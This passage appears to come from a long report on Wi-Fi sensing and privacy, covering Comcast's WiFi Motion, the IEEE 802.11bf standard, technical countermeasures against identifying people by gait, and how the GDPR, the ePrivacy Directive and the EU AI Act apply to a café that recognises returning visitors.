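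It would also need labels. The app could ask residents to walk past the devices one at a time, or the gateway could identify who was home from their phones and the parental-control profiles. The paid version of Xfinity Shield includes an indoor camera, which could label walks by matching video with Wi-Fi, as ViFi-ReID did. Comcast has announced none of these methods.

Finally, Comcast would have to install a model that uses the measurements. According to TechSpot, WiFi Motion reached existing gateways through an Xfinity app update, so Comcast has already added a function to routers in people's homes without replacing them. Comcast plans to add more features to Xfinity Shield in 2027 but has not said that identification is one of them.

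Such a model would have an easier task in a home than in the café in the protest example, because it would have to tell apart perhaps four people and the devices usually stay where they are. BFId's accuracy fell sharply on recordings from another month, but a gateway could collect new labelled recordings of people walking every day and retrain the model before the old ones went out of date. Guests and groups would still cause errors, and no published experiment has tested this kind of retraining in an occupied home.

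Customers could see only some of these changes. They would notice if the app asked for names or displayed "Anna came home" instead of "motion detected". They could read a new privacy policy, though few people do. They would probably not notice if the gateway began to store raw measurements, because it uploads data directly to Comcast's network, bypassing any equipment the customer controls. Labels could also be taken from phone connections without the customer doing anything new.

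Alex Blake of TechRadar, as reported by The Next Web, fears that a future update could turn WiFi Motion on by default. There is no evidence that Comcast has done this. One TidBITS reader said that the company had several times remotely turned the Wi-Fi radios in a Comcast business router back on after they had been switched off. This single account concerns a different setting, but it illustrates how little control a customer may have over a router that the provider manages. Customers who use their own router avoid WiFi Motion, since it works only with Comcast's gateways.

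## The IEEE 802.11bf sensing standard and the technical protections on offer

IEEE 802.11bf, an amendment to the Wi-Fi standard, gives devices from different manufacturers a common way to sense, unlike WiFi Motion, which depends on one company's equipment. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) approved the amendment on 28 May 2025 and published it on 26 September.

The amendment (IEEE, 2025) defines sensing as taking measurements that might help to estimate the range, speed and motion of objects, and gives presence detection, motion detection and gesture classification as examples. The measurements could also be used to identify people, although the amendment doesn't list this as an example. Its technical editor, da Silva, explained in *Intro to Wi-Fi Sensing and IEEE 802.11bf* (2022) that the algorithms for processing the measurements were outside the amendment's scope.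 Manufacturers therefore decide whether a product detects movement or recognises people.

### From request to report

Sensing is optional for Wi-Fi 6 and Wi-Fi 7 devices. Two devices that support it first exchange lists of their capabilities. One of them, the initiator, then requests a session and proposes the settings: the channel width, the number of data streams, which device transmits, which one measures, and whether the initiator wants a report. The other device should reply within 20 milliseconds, and can accept the proposal, refuse it or suggest different settings. Once the devices agree, the settings stay fixed until the session ends. Either device can end the session at any time, and it expires if unused.

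Suppose a router has sessions with a television, a speaker and a printer. It polls all three, and if the printer doesn't respond, the router leaves it out of this round. The router then sends a sounding packet, and the television measures how it arrives. Next, the router signals the speaker to send a sounding packet and measures that packet itself. Finally, the television reports its measurement to the router.

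In an optional variant, one client transmits and the others measure, so a person can disturb a link that doesn't involve the router. With three clients, this raises the number of possible links from three to six.

For the usual Wi-Fi bands, the report contains CSI rather than the compressed angles of BFI. A device can report one subcarrier in every 4, 8 or 16. A report can be up to 120 kilobytes (32 segments of 3,750 bytes), compared with about three kilobytes for the BFI report in the earlier example. The amendment has separate procedures for frequencies above 45 GHz, where the waves are a few millimetres long. Reports at these frequencies can contain an image of the reflections by distance, speed and direction, or a list of detected targets.

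Several rules keep the equipment from distorting the results. A device has to use the same antennas in the same order throughout a session and should transmit at constant power. It must not aim its sounding packets, which avoids the mixing that Kamath and colleagues found in ordinary traffic. These rules help a motion detector distinguish a change in the room from a change in the radio. They would help an identification system in the same way, but they do not correct for moved furniture or different clothes.

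A router schedules measurements in time windows, and a client can measure only one round of sounding per window in each session. If there is one window per beacon interval, typically about a tenth of a second, the client takes about ten measurements per second. That matches the BFI rate in the Karlsruhe experiment but is far below the 250 per second that XModal-ID needs. The router can reach higher rates by measuring a client's signal several times in one window. A client can also start its own session and measure as often as the router allows.

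### Sensing by proxy

A phone or laptop can ask the router to run the measurements on its behalf, which the amendment calls sensing by proxy. The request can specify how many devices should take part and list preferred ones by hardware address. The router then sets up sessions with the devices and passes the results to the phone. The phone doesn't have to transmit or measure anything itself, or be connected to the network.

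Until now, collecting CSI usually required a particular chip and modified software. With sensing by proxy, a phone could in principle collect CSI from devices all over a flat through a standard request. Whether an ordinary app could do so depends on the manufacturers of the phone and the router, because the amendment does not require them to give apps access.

### Security for devices, not for people

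In *BFId* (October 2025), Todt and colleagues wrote that IEEE was planning to standardise sensing "without any privacy protections". They were right that the standard does not protect the people being sensed, but they overlooked some protection it gives the data.

The amendment includes an encrypted version of the sensing report for devices that share keys, so an outsider who intercepts it cannot read the CSI. A router can also be configured to require devices that have not joined the network to set up keys before they request a session, and it must then discard requests from devices without keys. Sharing a key does not by itself show that the people in the room have agreed to sensing.

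The amendment leaves the sounding packets unprotected. For measuring distance, Wi-Fi has secure training symbols that outsiders cannot predict, but the amendment turns these off for sensing. Anyone in range with suitable equipment can therefore calculate the CSI for their own position, even if the report is encrypted.

The standard lets devices refuse a sensing session but gives people no way to refuse being sensed. None of its procedures involves notifying people that sensing is under way or getting their consent, and its table of contents lists no clause on privacy. IEEE asks users to consider data privacy, and leaves legal compliance to them, in notices it prints at the front of all its standards.

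### The working group's reasons

The volunteers who drafted 802.11bf discussed these questions for years. In *offline discussion on NDP/NDPA format for WLAN sensing* (2022), an email to the group, a participant who signed as Mike wrote that it was unclear whether secure training symbols mattered for sensing. He thought someone first had to work out which threats a secure system should address. Participants in a meeting agreed that it made no sense to adopt security mechanisms before identifying those threats, according to the email *Offline sensing security requirements session*.

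A June 2023 document (IEEE, 2023) noted that members had raised the issue of privacy long before without reaching agreement. It asked whether the problem was specific to 802.11bf or a general one outside the group's scope.

The 2024 ballot on the draft passed with about 90% approval and drew 207 comments, according to IEEE. One commenter objected that Wi-Fi sensing, unlike image sensing, had no procedures to protect privacy (IEEE, 2024). The commenter asked the group either to add a mechanism or to state that the sensing procedure "provides no means of privacy protection". The proposed response in the revised document (IEEE, 2024) was to reject the comment because the group had not agreed on how sensing affects privacy, and because sensing uses packets and exchanges that resemble those already in Wi-Fi, such as the ones for measuring distance. The final text does not include the sentence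 the commenter wanted.

The second reason is partly convincing. Todt and colleagues identified people from feedback that routers have collected since Wi-Fi 5, and Comcast offered motion detection before the amendment came out, so leaving sensing out of the standard would not have prevented either. But the amendment adds a way for one device to request regular CSI from many others, including devices by other manufacturers. The proposed statement would have required no technical changes, and it would have made clear to manufacturers that they had to deal with privacy themselves.

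### Adoption so far

There appear to be no public figures on how many chips or products support 802.11bf. *IEEE 802.11bf*, a paper by Ropitault, Blandino and colleagues from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, presents the amendment as a way to make Wi-Fi sensing widespread, but this is an aim, not evidence of adoption. WiFi Motion is not evidence of adoption either, because it is older than the published amendment. The CSI tools that Baydemir and colleagues compared in October 2026 still depended on particular chips, so even if many devices support the standard, researchers do not yet seem to benefit from it.

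### Encrypting the feedback

The value of a protection depends on who is collecting the data. An outsider may listen from the street or the next table. The network operator controls the router, directly, as a café owner might, or remotely, as Comcast does. A third party may also receive measurements that the operator exports, for example to train a model.

Encryption is the most direct defence against an outsider who records BFI. A client that has joined a password-protected network already shares keys with the router and could use them to encrypt its beamforming reports. An observer would still see that a report had been sent, but not the angles in it. The 802.11bf amendment encrypts its own reports this way, but its list of changes does not include the older beamforming report.

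One drawback is delay. For sensing, 802.11bf gives a device more time to prepare by letting it report the previous measurement, but a router that aims its signal needs a recent one, especially if the client is moving. Compatibility is a bigger problem because existing clients would keep sending readable reports unless their manufacturers could update them. The router would have to accept these reports or stop aiming at those clients, which would slow their connections. An observer needs readable reports from only one client, so a single old device, such as a printer, could remove the protection for everyone in the room.

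An outsider could also fall back on measuring CSI directly, though this worked badly from outside the building in the LeakyBeam tests. Encryption would therefore make covert observation much harder but not impossible.

Another amendment, 802.11bi, deals with privacy. According to IEEE's *802.11 Wireless Local Area Networks*, it came out on 23 October 2026. A participant quoted in minutes from July 2025 (IEEE, 2025) described the original aim as making it harder for eavesdroppers to track people through their devices. The group's public updates do not make clear whether 802.11bi also encrypts beamforming reports. IEEE makes its Wi-Fi standards free to download six months after publication, which for 802.11bi means April 2027.

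Even if 802.11bi leaves the reports readable, it could make them harder to label. The observer in the protest scenario relies on the target's phone for labels. The reports would still contain information about the target's body, but an observer who could no longer follow the phone from one visit to the next would need another source of labels, such as a camera.

### Sending fewer reports

A router could also request feedback less often. This needs no new standard, and its main drawback is that the router aims its signal less accurately at moving clients. The change offers little protection against BFId, whose accuracy fell only slightly when Todt and colleagues removed reports.

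A lower feedback rate works better against methods that follow the swing of a leg, such as XModal-ID, than against those that detect a person's presence, which need far fewer measurements. Someone who breathes 15 times a minute produces a 0.25 Hz rhythm, which an observer can in principle follow with just over one report every two seconds. To hide breathing, a router would have to collect feedback so rarely that beamforming would be of little use to a moving phone.

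### Adding noise to the training symbols

A transmitter can mislead receivers by secretly multiplying the training symbols S by a random factor G. If the channel is H, the received signal becomes SGH, and a receiver that divides it by S gets GH instead of H. When G changes from packet to packet, the room seems to change even if nobody moves.

This can also disrupt communication. If the transmitter distorts only the training symbols, the receiver applies the wrong correction to the data. If it distorts the data in the same way, the receiver corrects for G automatically, but frequencies that G weakens become more vulnerable to noise. Todt and colleagues expect both approaches to reduce bandwidth.

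They reviewed several prototypes and found that the noise greatly reduced the accuracy of sensing, mainly in systems that locate people. The prototypes used software-defined radios, laboratory devices that can transmit almost any signal, rather than ordinary routers. The results therefore don't show how much noise would prevent identification, or how it would affect Wi-Fi performance in a busy home.

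The noise would also need a different design to protect BFI. If G is the same for every antenna, it cancels out of the report, which stays as informative as before. G would have to vary between antennas, and the router would have to account for that variation when it aims its signal.

### Surfaces that disturb the channel

An intelligent reflecting surface is a panel whose elements can change how they reflect radio waves. Changing them at random adds a moving reflection to the room, which mixes with the reflections from people. The router and its clients need no modification, but someone has to buy, place and power the panel. Todt and colleagues again found only laboratory prototypes and expect slower connections. They conclude that no promising real-world protection against Wi-Fi sensing exists yet.

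A router's operator knows what noise the router adds and can remove it, but does not know how a panel controlled by a resident is altering the signal. A tenant could therefore use a panel to interfere with measurements by the landlord's router. The landlord might still average out the disturbance over many packets or use a link that the panel barely affects. A café customer would probably be unable to install a panel.

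### Adding noise before data leaves the operator

An operator that shares measurements can add noise to them first. *Differentially Private Feature Release for Wireless Sensing* (December 2025), by Yilmaz, Aksoy and colleagues, applies differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much a release can reveal about its input. A random procedure M satisfies it if, for any two inputs D and D′ that differ in one protected unit, such as one person's recording, and any set of outputs A,

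P(M(D) ∈ A) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ A) + δ

The parameter ε is the privacy budget, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. A smaller ε requires more noise and gives stronger protection. Yilmaz and colleagues consider values from 0.5 to 2 practical. Suppose an attacker initially thinks D and D′ are equally likely. If δ is negligible, the release can raise the attacker's confidence in the right answer to at most 62% when ε is 0.5, and to at most 88% when ε is 2.

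Their method converts CSI into a spectrogram and caps large values so that no single recording can change the result too much. It then estimates which parts of the spectrogram matter most for the intended task, such as recognising activities. It adds less random noise to those parts and more to the others, within the same total budget.

Yilmaz and colleagues tested the method on activity recognition, body pose and breathing. The data remained more useful than with uniform noise at the same budget. They also report that attacks were substantially less successful at inferring a person's identity or location, or whether someone's data was in the training set.

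The guarantee weakens as releases accumulate. Under the simplest accounting rule, ten releases with ε = 0.5 each add up to ε = 5, which raises the limit on the attacker's confidence to over 99%. An operator who exports a spectrogram every time someone walks past would soon exceed any reasonable privacy budget. The operator also keeps the original CSI, so the method protects people only from whoever receives the exported data.

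### What is left when the operator is the observer

| Protection | Outsider | Network operator | Recipient of exported data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted feedback | Hides BFI; direct CSI measurement remains possible | No effect | No effect |
| Fewer reports | Little effect on BFId; stops methods that need fast sampling | No effect, since the operator sets the rate | Same limits as for an outsider, if the operator collects less |
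| Noise in training symbols | Reduced location accuracy in prototypes | No effect if the operator controls the noise | No effect if the operator removes the noise |
| Reflecting surface | Reduced location accuracy in prototypes | May disturb measurements if someone else controls the panel | Depends on what the operator could measure |
| Differentially private release | No effect | No effect | Limits what each release reveals |

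No radio-level measure reliably stops the operator from sensing people. The router has to measure the channel to communicate, and it holds the keys to any encrypted feedback. An operator can protect people, for instance by processing CSI inside the router and storing only the time of a movement, but can also undo this with a software update.

A household that distrusts its internet provider can buy its own router, but customers in a café can't replace the café's router and would find it hard to check what it records. Only legal rules can require the café to tell them, limit how long it keeps the measurements, or forbid it to train a model that recognises them.

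## European data protection law applied to a café's Wi-Fi

A café owner in an EU country wants to know how often customers come back. Software on the café's router stores the beamforming reports that the printer and customers' laptops send, uses them to convert each customer's walk from the door to the counter into a signature, and compares it with earlier ones. The software records a woman who has left her phone at home as visitor 57, but the owner does not know her name. In a second version, the owner records nothing, but a man at a corner table collects the same reports on his laptop and analyses them in the same way.

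The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, puts duties on the controller, meaning whoever decides why and how to use the data. The controller is the owner in the first version and the man in the second. The GDPR's definitions do not depend on the type of sensor, but the most relevant official guidance on observing people in a physical space deals with "optical or audio-visual" monitoring. That guidance, *Guidelines 3/2019 on processing of personal data through video devices* (2020), comes from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators. It does not bind courts, and it applies to Wi-Fi only by analogy.

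### Personal data without a name

Under Article 4(1) of the GDPR, information is personal data if it relates to an identified or identifiable living person. Recital 26, one of the explanatory passages before the articles, makes identifiability depend on all the means that the controller or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. One example is singling out, which means distinguishing one person from others, with or without a name. Visitor 57's record singles her out because it separates her visits from everyone else's.

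The owner could probably also find out her name. If visitor 57 reaches the counter at 8:42 and a card payment follows at 8:43, the owner may be able to learn it from the payment, a security camera or a barista who knows her. The man at the corner table cannot see the payments, but he can take a photograph or listen for the name on her order. She is therefore likely to be identifiable to both of them even if identification requires a name.

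In *Case C-413/23 P* (2025), known as *EDPS v SRB*, the Court of Justice of the EU clarified how the status of data as personal can depend on who holds it. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from a bank's former shareholders and creditors. It replaced their names with codes and sent comments to the consultancy Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees EU institutions, objected that the SRB had not told people about Deloitte. The court held that whether coded data is personal depends on circumstances such as whether the recipient can reasonably identify the person, according to Inside Privacy's *EU Court of Justice clarifies the concept of personal data*. But it assessed the duty to inform people from the SRB's viewpoint at the time of collection, as Clifford Chance's *Pseudonymized data after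 EDPS v SRB* (2025) explains. The case concerned a separate regulation for EU institutions, but Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* points out that its definition of personal data is identical to the GDPR's.

Suppose the café sells its signatures, without names or times, to a marketing firm. The firm may have no realistic way to find out who visitor 57 is. BFId models trained at one position were mostly less than 5% accurate at another, so the firm would be unlikely to recognise her with its own sensors elsewhere. The signatures might then not be personal data for the firm, but they would still be personal data for the café, which would have to tell visitors about the firm. If the firm also received the café's camera footage, it could probably identify people, and the GDPR would apply to it too.

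An ordinary router also receives reports that contain traces of passing bodies. It uses them to aim its signal and then discards them. The EDPB gives the example of a parking camera to which the GDPR does not apply because it collects no information that could identify passers-by. By the same reasoning, the GDPR probably does not cover the router's momentary use of the reports, at least for people without devices.

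A café that stores reports for a month but has no recognition model is a harder case. It could say that it cannot tell anyone apart. A regulator could answer that Todt and colleagues told people apart with a standard neural network, and that the café could label the recordings from its payment records. The café's best reply would be that accuracy across months was close to chance in *MultiGait*. Under Recital 26, whether people are identifiable depends partly on the technology available at the time and on technological developments, so this defence could weaken while the café still holds the recordings.

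### When the measurements become biometric data

Article 4(14) defines biometric data as personal data resulting from specific technical processing of physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics that allow or confirm a person's unique identification. Article 9 prohibits using such data "for the purpose of uniquely identifying a natural person" unless an exception applies. The definition does not require an image. Gait is a behavioural characteristic and build is a physical one, and the EDPB lists gait, faces and speech as raw data from which systems make biometric templates.

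Clothes are not a characteristic of the body, however. BFId may have recognised people partly by their shoes or by the conditions during their appointment. If the café's model did the same, the owner could argue that its signatures are not biometric data. This would be hard to prove, since even the Karlsruhe researchers could not establish exactly what their model had learned. Even if the owner succeeded, the signatures would still be personal data.

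The requirement of technical processing separates raw recordings from signatures. According to the EDPB, video footage is not biometric data unless someone has specifically processed it to help identify a person. By analogy, a file of beamforming reports is not yet biometric data, but visitor 57's signature is. The owner could therefore record customers for weeks without falling under Article 9 until the software calculates signatures. The EDPB warns that a database of raw data may be at least as dangerous as one of templates, because anyone can build new templates from the raw data, and tells controllers to delete it.

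The owner's purpose decides whether Article 9 applies. According to the EDPB, the article does not cover a shop that sorts customers by age and gender for advertising, provided that it does not create templates to identify individuals. For the same reason, it would not cover a café that only counts people. But detecting that a particular person has re-entered an area falls under Article 9 "from the start", even if the person is not named and the aim is only to show them more advertisements. Linking visitor 57's visits is almost exactly this case, except that the café uses a router instead of a camera.

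The legal position is less clear if the system does not work. Article 4(14) sets no minimum accuracy, but data that produce the right match about 1% of the time hardly "allow" unique identification. A court could decide that a café using BFId to link visits a month apart was attempting biometric identification without having biometric data. The EDPB's emphasis on purpose supports treating the data as biometric anyway. Wrong matches would add strangers' visits to visitor 57's record, which conflicts with the GDPR's separate requirement that personal data be accurate.

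Todt and colleagues, who intended to identify people from their recordings, took the cautious view and told BFId participants that they would record Article 9 biometric data. Their classification is not a ruling, and it does not mean that every file of beamforming reports is biometric data.

### Consent from everyone in range

The owner needs both a legal basis under Article 6 and an exception under Article 9 to use biometric data. Few of the exceptions could apply to a café. The exception for protecting someone's vital interests covers emergencies in which that person cannot consent. Another covers data that people have manifestly made public, but the EDPB says that people do not do this by walking into a camera's range. The EDPB expects private businesses to need explicit consent in most cases.

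The owner might offer regulars a free coffee if they enrol, but the system would have to calculate a signature for everyone who came in to check who had enrolled. The EDPB discusses a hotel that uses face recognition to alert its manager when a VIP arrives. The VIPs have consented, but the system is unlawful unless all the other guests it scans have consented too. In a similar example, deleting the other people's templates as quickly as possible does not make the system lawful.

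For cameras, the EDPB suggests separate entrances or a button that starts the recognition. Neither works well with Wi-Fi. Even if a customer pressed a button to start the measurement, anyone else near the link would also affect the reports. The café would need something like a shielded passage that only enrolled customers used. It would also have to serve people who refused, without charging them extra.

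A barista walks past the devices hundreds of times a day, so the system could enrol her more easily than any customer. Any consent she gave would be legally doubtful, because employees can seldom refuse their employer freely.

A café that only counts people can avoid Article 9. If its data are personal, it can rely on legitimate interests, one of the legal bases in Article 6. The owner would then have to show a real and present interest and explain why a less intrusive method, such as counting receipts, would not work. The owner would also have to justify storing the data. For video, the EDPB considers a few days enough in most cases and expects stronger reasons beyond 72 hours, but any study of return visits needs records kept for weeks.

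Customers can object to processing based on legitimate interests. The European Data Protection Board considers a camera lawful only if the controller can stop it immediately on request, can get people's approval before they enter a restricted area, or has compelling grounds to continue despite an objection. A café can stop recording Wi-Fi signals, but it cannot exclude one customer from the measurements while she crosses the room.

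### A warning sign for an area nobody can see

A controller must inform people whether or not the sensor is visible. Article 13 of the GDPR applies when a controller collects data by observing someone, and the EDPB lists cameras as one example of equipment used to do this. For video, the EDPB recommends a sign at about eye level that people can read before they enter the monitored area. The sign should name the controller, the purpose and people's rights, and mention anything that might surprise them. A longer notice should be available nearby.

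A sign warning of a camera need not show where the camera is, but people must be able to estimate which area it covers, so that they can avoid it or change their behaviour. With Wi-Fi, even the café owner may not know which area is covered, because each connected device that sends beamforming reports adds another link to the router. When a customer opens a laptop by the window, the network may begin to detect people on the pavement, and it may stop when she leaves. A sign on the door would come too late for passers-by, and the neighbour upstairs would not see it.

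The owner could limit the area where people are recognised by using reports only from a printer in the middle of the room and discarding weak disturbances. The sign could then describe that area and say plainly that the café's Wi-Fi recognises returning visitors. A sign saying only "Free Wi-Fi" would not be enough, because it doesn't indicate that visitors are recognised. The difficulty is practical, since Article 13 already requires the owner to provide this information.

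### The man at the corner table and the household exemption

The GDPR does not apply to a private individual's "purely personal or household activity". The man with the laptop might claim this exemption because he is not running a business. In *Ryneš* (2014), the Court of Justice considered a home camera that recorded part of the street. It ruled, as quoted by the EDPB, that constant recording is not a purely personal or household activity if it covers "even partially, a public space" and so points outwards from the home.

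Some private recordings made in public are still exempt from the GDPR. The EDPB gives the example of a tourist who films a holiday and shows the videos to family and friends. It considers the relationship between the people involved, the scale and frequency of the recording, and its possible harm. The man might also be exempt if he recorded five minutes of Wi-Fi to learn how it works. Repeatedly tracking strangers without their knowledge is much closer to surveillance, so he would then probably be a controller with the same duties as the owner.

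The exemption is more likely to apply in a home, but its limits there are less certain. The EDPB exempts someone who films their own fenced garden, which only the family regularly enters, as long as the recording does not cover a public space or a neighbour's property. A householder can tilt a camera away from the street, but Wi-Fi passes through walls. Hardly any sensor in a flat would qualify if the test is how far the signal travels. If the test is instead where the system can detect someone, a householder could keep the exemption by reducing the sensor's sensitivity. *Ryneš* does not settle which test applies, because the two would give largely the same result for a camera.

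A householder who uses motion sensing to check on a nanny also has a weaker claim to the household exemption than one who monitors an empty home, because the relationship with the nanny is partly professional. The exemption does not cover the company that provides the service, because according to Recital 18 the GDPR still applies to those who supply the means for household processing. An internet provider that stored a home's motion records in the EU would therefore have its own duties.

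### A rule that protects devices

The ePrivacy Directive, a separate EU law on electronic communications, is best known for cookie banners. Its Article 5(3) requires consent before anyone stores information on a user's terminal equipment, such as a phone or laptop, or gains access to information already there. It makes exceptions for transmitting a communication and for providing a service the user has requested. The rule applies whether or not the information is personal data.

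Visitor 57 carries no equipment, so Article 5(3) does not protect her. If the café measures the channel between its own router and printer, the measurement involves no customer's equipment.

Beamforming reports from a customer's laptop are more complicated. The router prompts the laptop to measure the channel and send back the result. One could argue that the café is gaining access to information on the laptop, and that the exception for transmission covers using the report to aim the signal but not to recognise people. But the laptop produces the report in order to send it, and the café only keeps what it receives. The argument is weaker still for the man at the corner table, who requests no reports and only listens to those being sent. Even if the argument succeeded, the café would need consent from the laptop's owner, not from the woman whose walk affected the report.

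This gap matters most for systems that never identify anyone. A café that reads an identifier from phones generally needs consent, even if it cannot find out who owns the phones. If it instead counts people by how their bodies affect radio signals and keeps only the totals, Article 5(3) does not apply, and the GDPR may not either.

### Whether the trained model is personal data

The owner might delete every recording and signature and keep only the trained model. The Irish regulator had asked the EDPB whether an AI model trained on personal data itself counts as personal data. In *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the EDPB replied that regulators have to decide case by case. Information about people can remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters even if those parameters contain no readable record of anyone.

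A model is anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data about the people in its training data, or obtain such data by querying the model, whether on purpose or by accident. This test takes into account all the means that someone might reasonably use. A model fails it if its purpose is to provide information about those people. The EDPB gives the example of a model trained to imitate a particular person's voice.

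A classifier like BFId comes close to that example, since it only reports which enrolled person is walking past. Its weights are therefore probably personal data while the café holds them, because the café has the router and sees her walk in. Under *EDPS v SRB*, the weights might not be personal data for a stranger who obtained the file alone, since the answer "57" would not identify her to someone with neither a new recording of her nor the list that explains the number.

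The answer may differ for a network like WhoFi, which turns any walk into a signature. The stored signatures are personal data for the café, but the network could have been trained entirely on people other than the café's visitors. It might then be anonymous with respect to visitor 57. Its anonymity with respect to the people it was trained on depends on tests, such as whether an attacker can tell that a particular person's walks were in the training data.

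If a café buys a ready-made product whose model contains personal data, the EDPB expects the café to check that the developer did not obtain the data unlawfully. If the developer unlawfully collected recordings of people walking but then made the model truly anonymous, the earlier breach should not affect the model's later use. A company could therefore break the law in training a signature network and still sell a product that others may use, though each café would need a lawful basis for the signatures it calculated itself.

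The opinion does not analyse Article 9, but it cites a 2023 judgment against Meta, which held that if someone collects sensitive and other data together and cannot separate them, the ban on processing sensitive data covers the whole set unless an exception applies. A café that trained a model on signatures from both consenting regulars and other customers could therefore not rely on the regulars' consent to justify using the whole set.

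### Removing visitor 57

Under Article 17, visitor 57 can demand that the café erase her data if it processed them unlawfully, or if she withdraws her consent and the café has no other legal basis. The café can easily delete her signature from a gallery. If it uses a classifier instead, deleting the output for number 57 stops the model from identifying her, but recordings of her walking have also influenced weights that the model uses for everyone. The most reliable remedy is to train a new model without her data. This is feasible for a small network, but it requires the other customers' raw recordings, which the café will have deleted if it followed the EDPB's advice.

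If a customer asks for her data, the café first has to find her record. Article 11 of the GDPR deals with controllers who cannot identify the person making a request. For a shopping centre with 30,000 visitors a day, the European Data Protection Board suggests that someone who wants a copy of their footage should say when they were there, to within about an hour, so that staff can look for their face. A beamforming report contains no image of a face, so the café would have to compare the time of her visit with its payment records or ask her to walk past the router again.

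The second method requires another biometric measurement from someone who wants her data deleted, and it can fail. If the café's system were as accurate as Argus, whose top match was wrong for about 15% of one-minute recordings, it would select the wrong record for about one request in seven. After a month, it might find no match. She would also struggle to get a useful copy of the raw data, because the café cannot easily remove other people from a radio measurement the way it can blur them in a video.

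### The Digital Omnibus

The European Commission proposed changes to these rules in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, one amendment to Article 4(1) would have established that data are not necessarily personal even if they could be used to identify someone. This could have helped the café argue that "visitor 57" was not personal data. SCL's *EDPB and EDPS issue opinion on Digital Omnibus* reports that the EDPB and the EDPS objected that the change would significantly narrow the definition of personal data and did not accurately reflect the case law.

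On 21 October 2026, the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, agreed to keep the current definition. Its position would add wording on pseudonymisation and on when a person is identifiable (The Brussels Times, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, 2026). It would also keep the ePrivacy rules but allow more uses without consent, such as measuring a website's audience. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position (Rudl, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). The European Parliament expects to agree its own position in February 2027. Negotiations between the institutions can begin only then, so the existing law still applies.

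Two proposed exceptions to Article 9 could affect biometric systems. One, according to Addleshaw Goddard, would let people prove their identity with biometric data under their sole control. A template that never leaves a customer's phone might qualify, but signatures stored on the café's router would not. The other exception concerns sensitive data in developing and operating AI. *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus* summarizes it as covering "incidental or residual" data, but the café would collect biometric data deliberately.

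Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* describes an earlier Council draft that shows how the second exception could weaken erasure. If removing sensitive data would require disproportionate effort, such as re-engineering the model, the controller could keep them but would have to protect them from further use. That would make little sense for a recognition model, which uses the data every time someone walks past.

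### Gaps in the text and problems of enforcement

| Rule | Effect for a person with no device and a hidden sensor | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR definitions | Cover linked visits, even without a name | Proof: what the model recognises, and how reliably |
| Duty to inform | Applies in full | Practice: the monitored area is hard to mark |
| Household exemption | Unlikely to excuse tracking in a café; may excuse sensing at home | Text: unclear for signals that pass through walls |
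| ePrivacy Article 5(3) | No protection | Text: the rule protects only users' equipment |
| Right to erasure | Covers the record and probably a classifier | Practice: finding the right record |

The EDPB could solve some of these problems without new legislation, for example by issuing guidelines on how to determine a Wi-Fi sensor's range or what information a sign should include. Extending Article 5(3) to people without devices would require an amendment, and the Council's October position keeps the current framework.

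Neither would help much if nobody knew about the recording. Under the GDPR, controllers must be able to show that they comply, so a regulator that suspects the café can demand its records, its contract with the software supplier and the files on its router. But regulators often depend on complaints, and the presence of a printer gives visitor 57 no reason to complain. She might become suspicious only if the café used the result, for example by greeting her with an offer for her tenth visit.

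The man at the corner table would be even harder to catch, because he only listens and so would not appear in the café's logs. A regulator would need access to his laptop to find the recordings, and a reason to look there. If police made the recordings to investigate crime, a separate law, Directive 2016/680, would apply instead of the GDPR.

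## The EU AI Act: is a Wi-Fi network a remote biometric identification system?

The GDPR governs what the café does with data about visitor 57, while the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act governs the software that recognises her. The Act bans a few uses of AI, including certain police uses of remote biometric identification in public places. It also places duties on the makers and users of systems it classes as high-risk, which include most other remote biometric identification systems. These rules apply to a router with a recognition model only if it meets the Act's definition of a remote biometric identification system.

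### Gait and body shape, with no mention of cameras

The European Commission's *Article 3* defines three terms that build on one another. Biometric data are personal data that result from specific technical processing relating to a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. Biometric identification is the automated recognition of human features to establish someone's identity by comparing their biometric data with biometric data stored for individuals in a database. A remote biometric identification system uses a reference database to do this without the person's active involvement, typically at a distance.

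None of these definitions requires a particular sensor, so radio measurements can qualify. The definition of biometric data gives only facial images and fingerprints as examples, but recital 15, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, also lists body shape, gait and posture among the features a system may recognise. The definition of remote identification applies "irrespectively of the particular technology, processes or types of biometric data used", according to the text in DATUREX's *Recital 17*.

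The AI Act's definition of biometric data omits the GDPR's condition that the data must allow or confirm a person's unique identification. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) explain that the Act also covers systems that sort people into categories or infer their emotions. A café whose recogniser rarely worked therefore could not argue that its data did not "allow" identification. It might still point to recital 14, under which "biometric data" should be interpreted in the light of the GDPR's definition.

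The data must still come from the body. According to the European Commission's draft, software that follows a person with a red scarf does not use biometric data, and neither does police software that tracks a suspect by clothing colour and body outline without matching biometric features. The maker of a Wi-Fi recogniser could try the same argument about shoes as under the GDPR. The argument would be weak for a product sold as recognising gait, because the Act determines a system's intended purpose partly from the maker's instructions and advertising.

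### Three Wi-Fi systems under the definition

None of the European Commission's examples of biometric systems measures radio waves reflected by a body, so applying the definition to Wi-Fi requires inference. A motion detector such as WiFi Motion is the easiest case, because the draft excludes systems that only detect the presence of humans, such as thermal cameras that count passengers on a train. Even if a parent can guess who set off an alert, the software has not compared measurements of anyone's body with other data.

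The café's signature software is much closer to the definition. It turns a walk into biometric data and compares the result with a gallery of earlier signatures, while the customer does nothing except walk to the counter. The remaining question is whether recognising an unnamed visitor establishes her identity. A classifier with a fixed list of people, such as BFId or Argus, raises a different problem because it is clearly meant to identify people but has no gallery.

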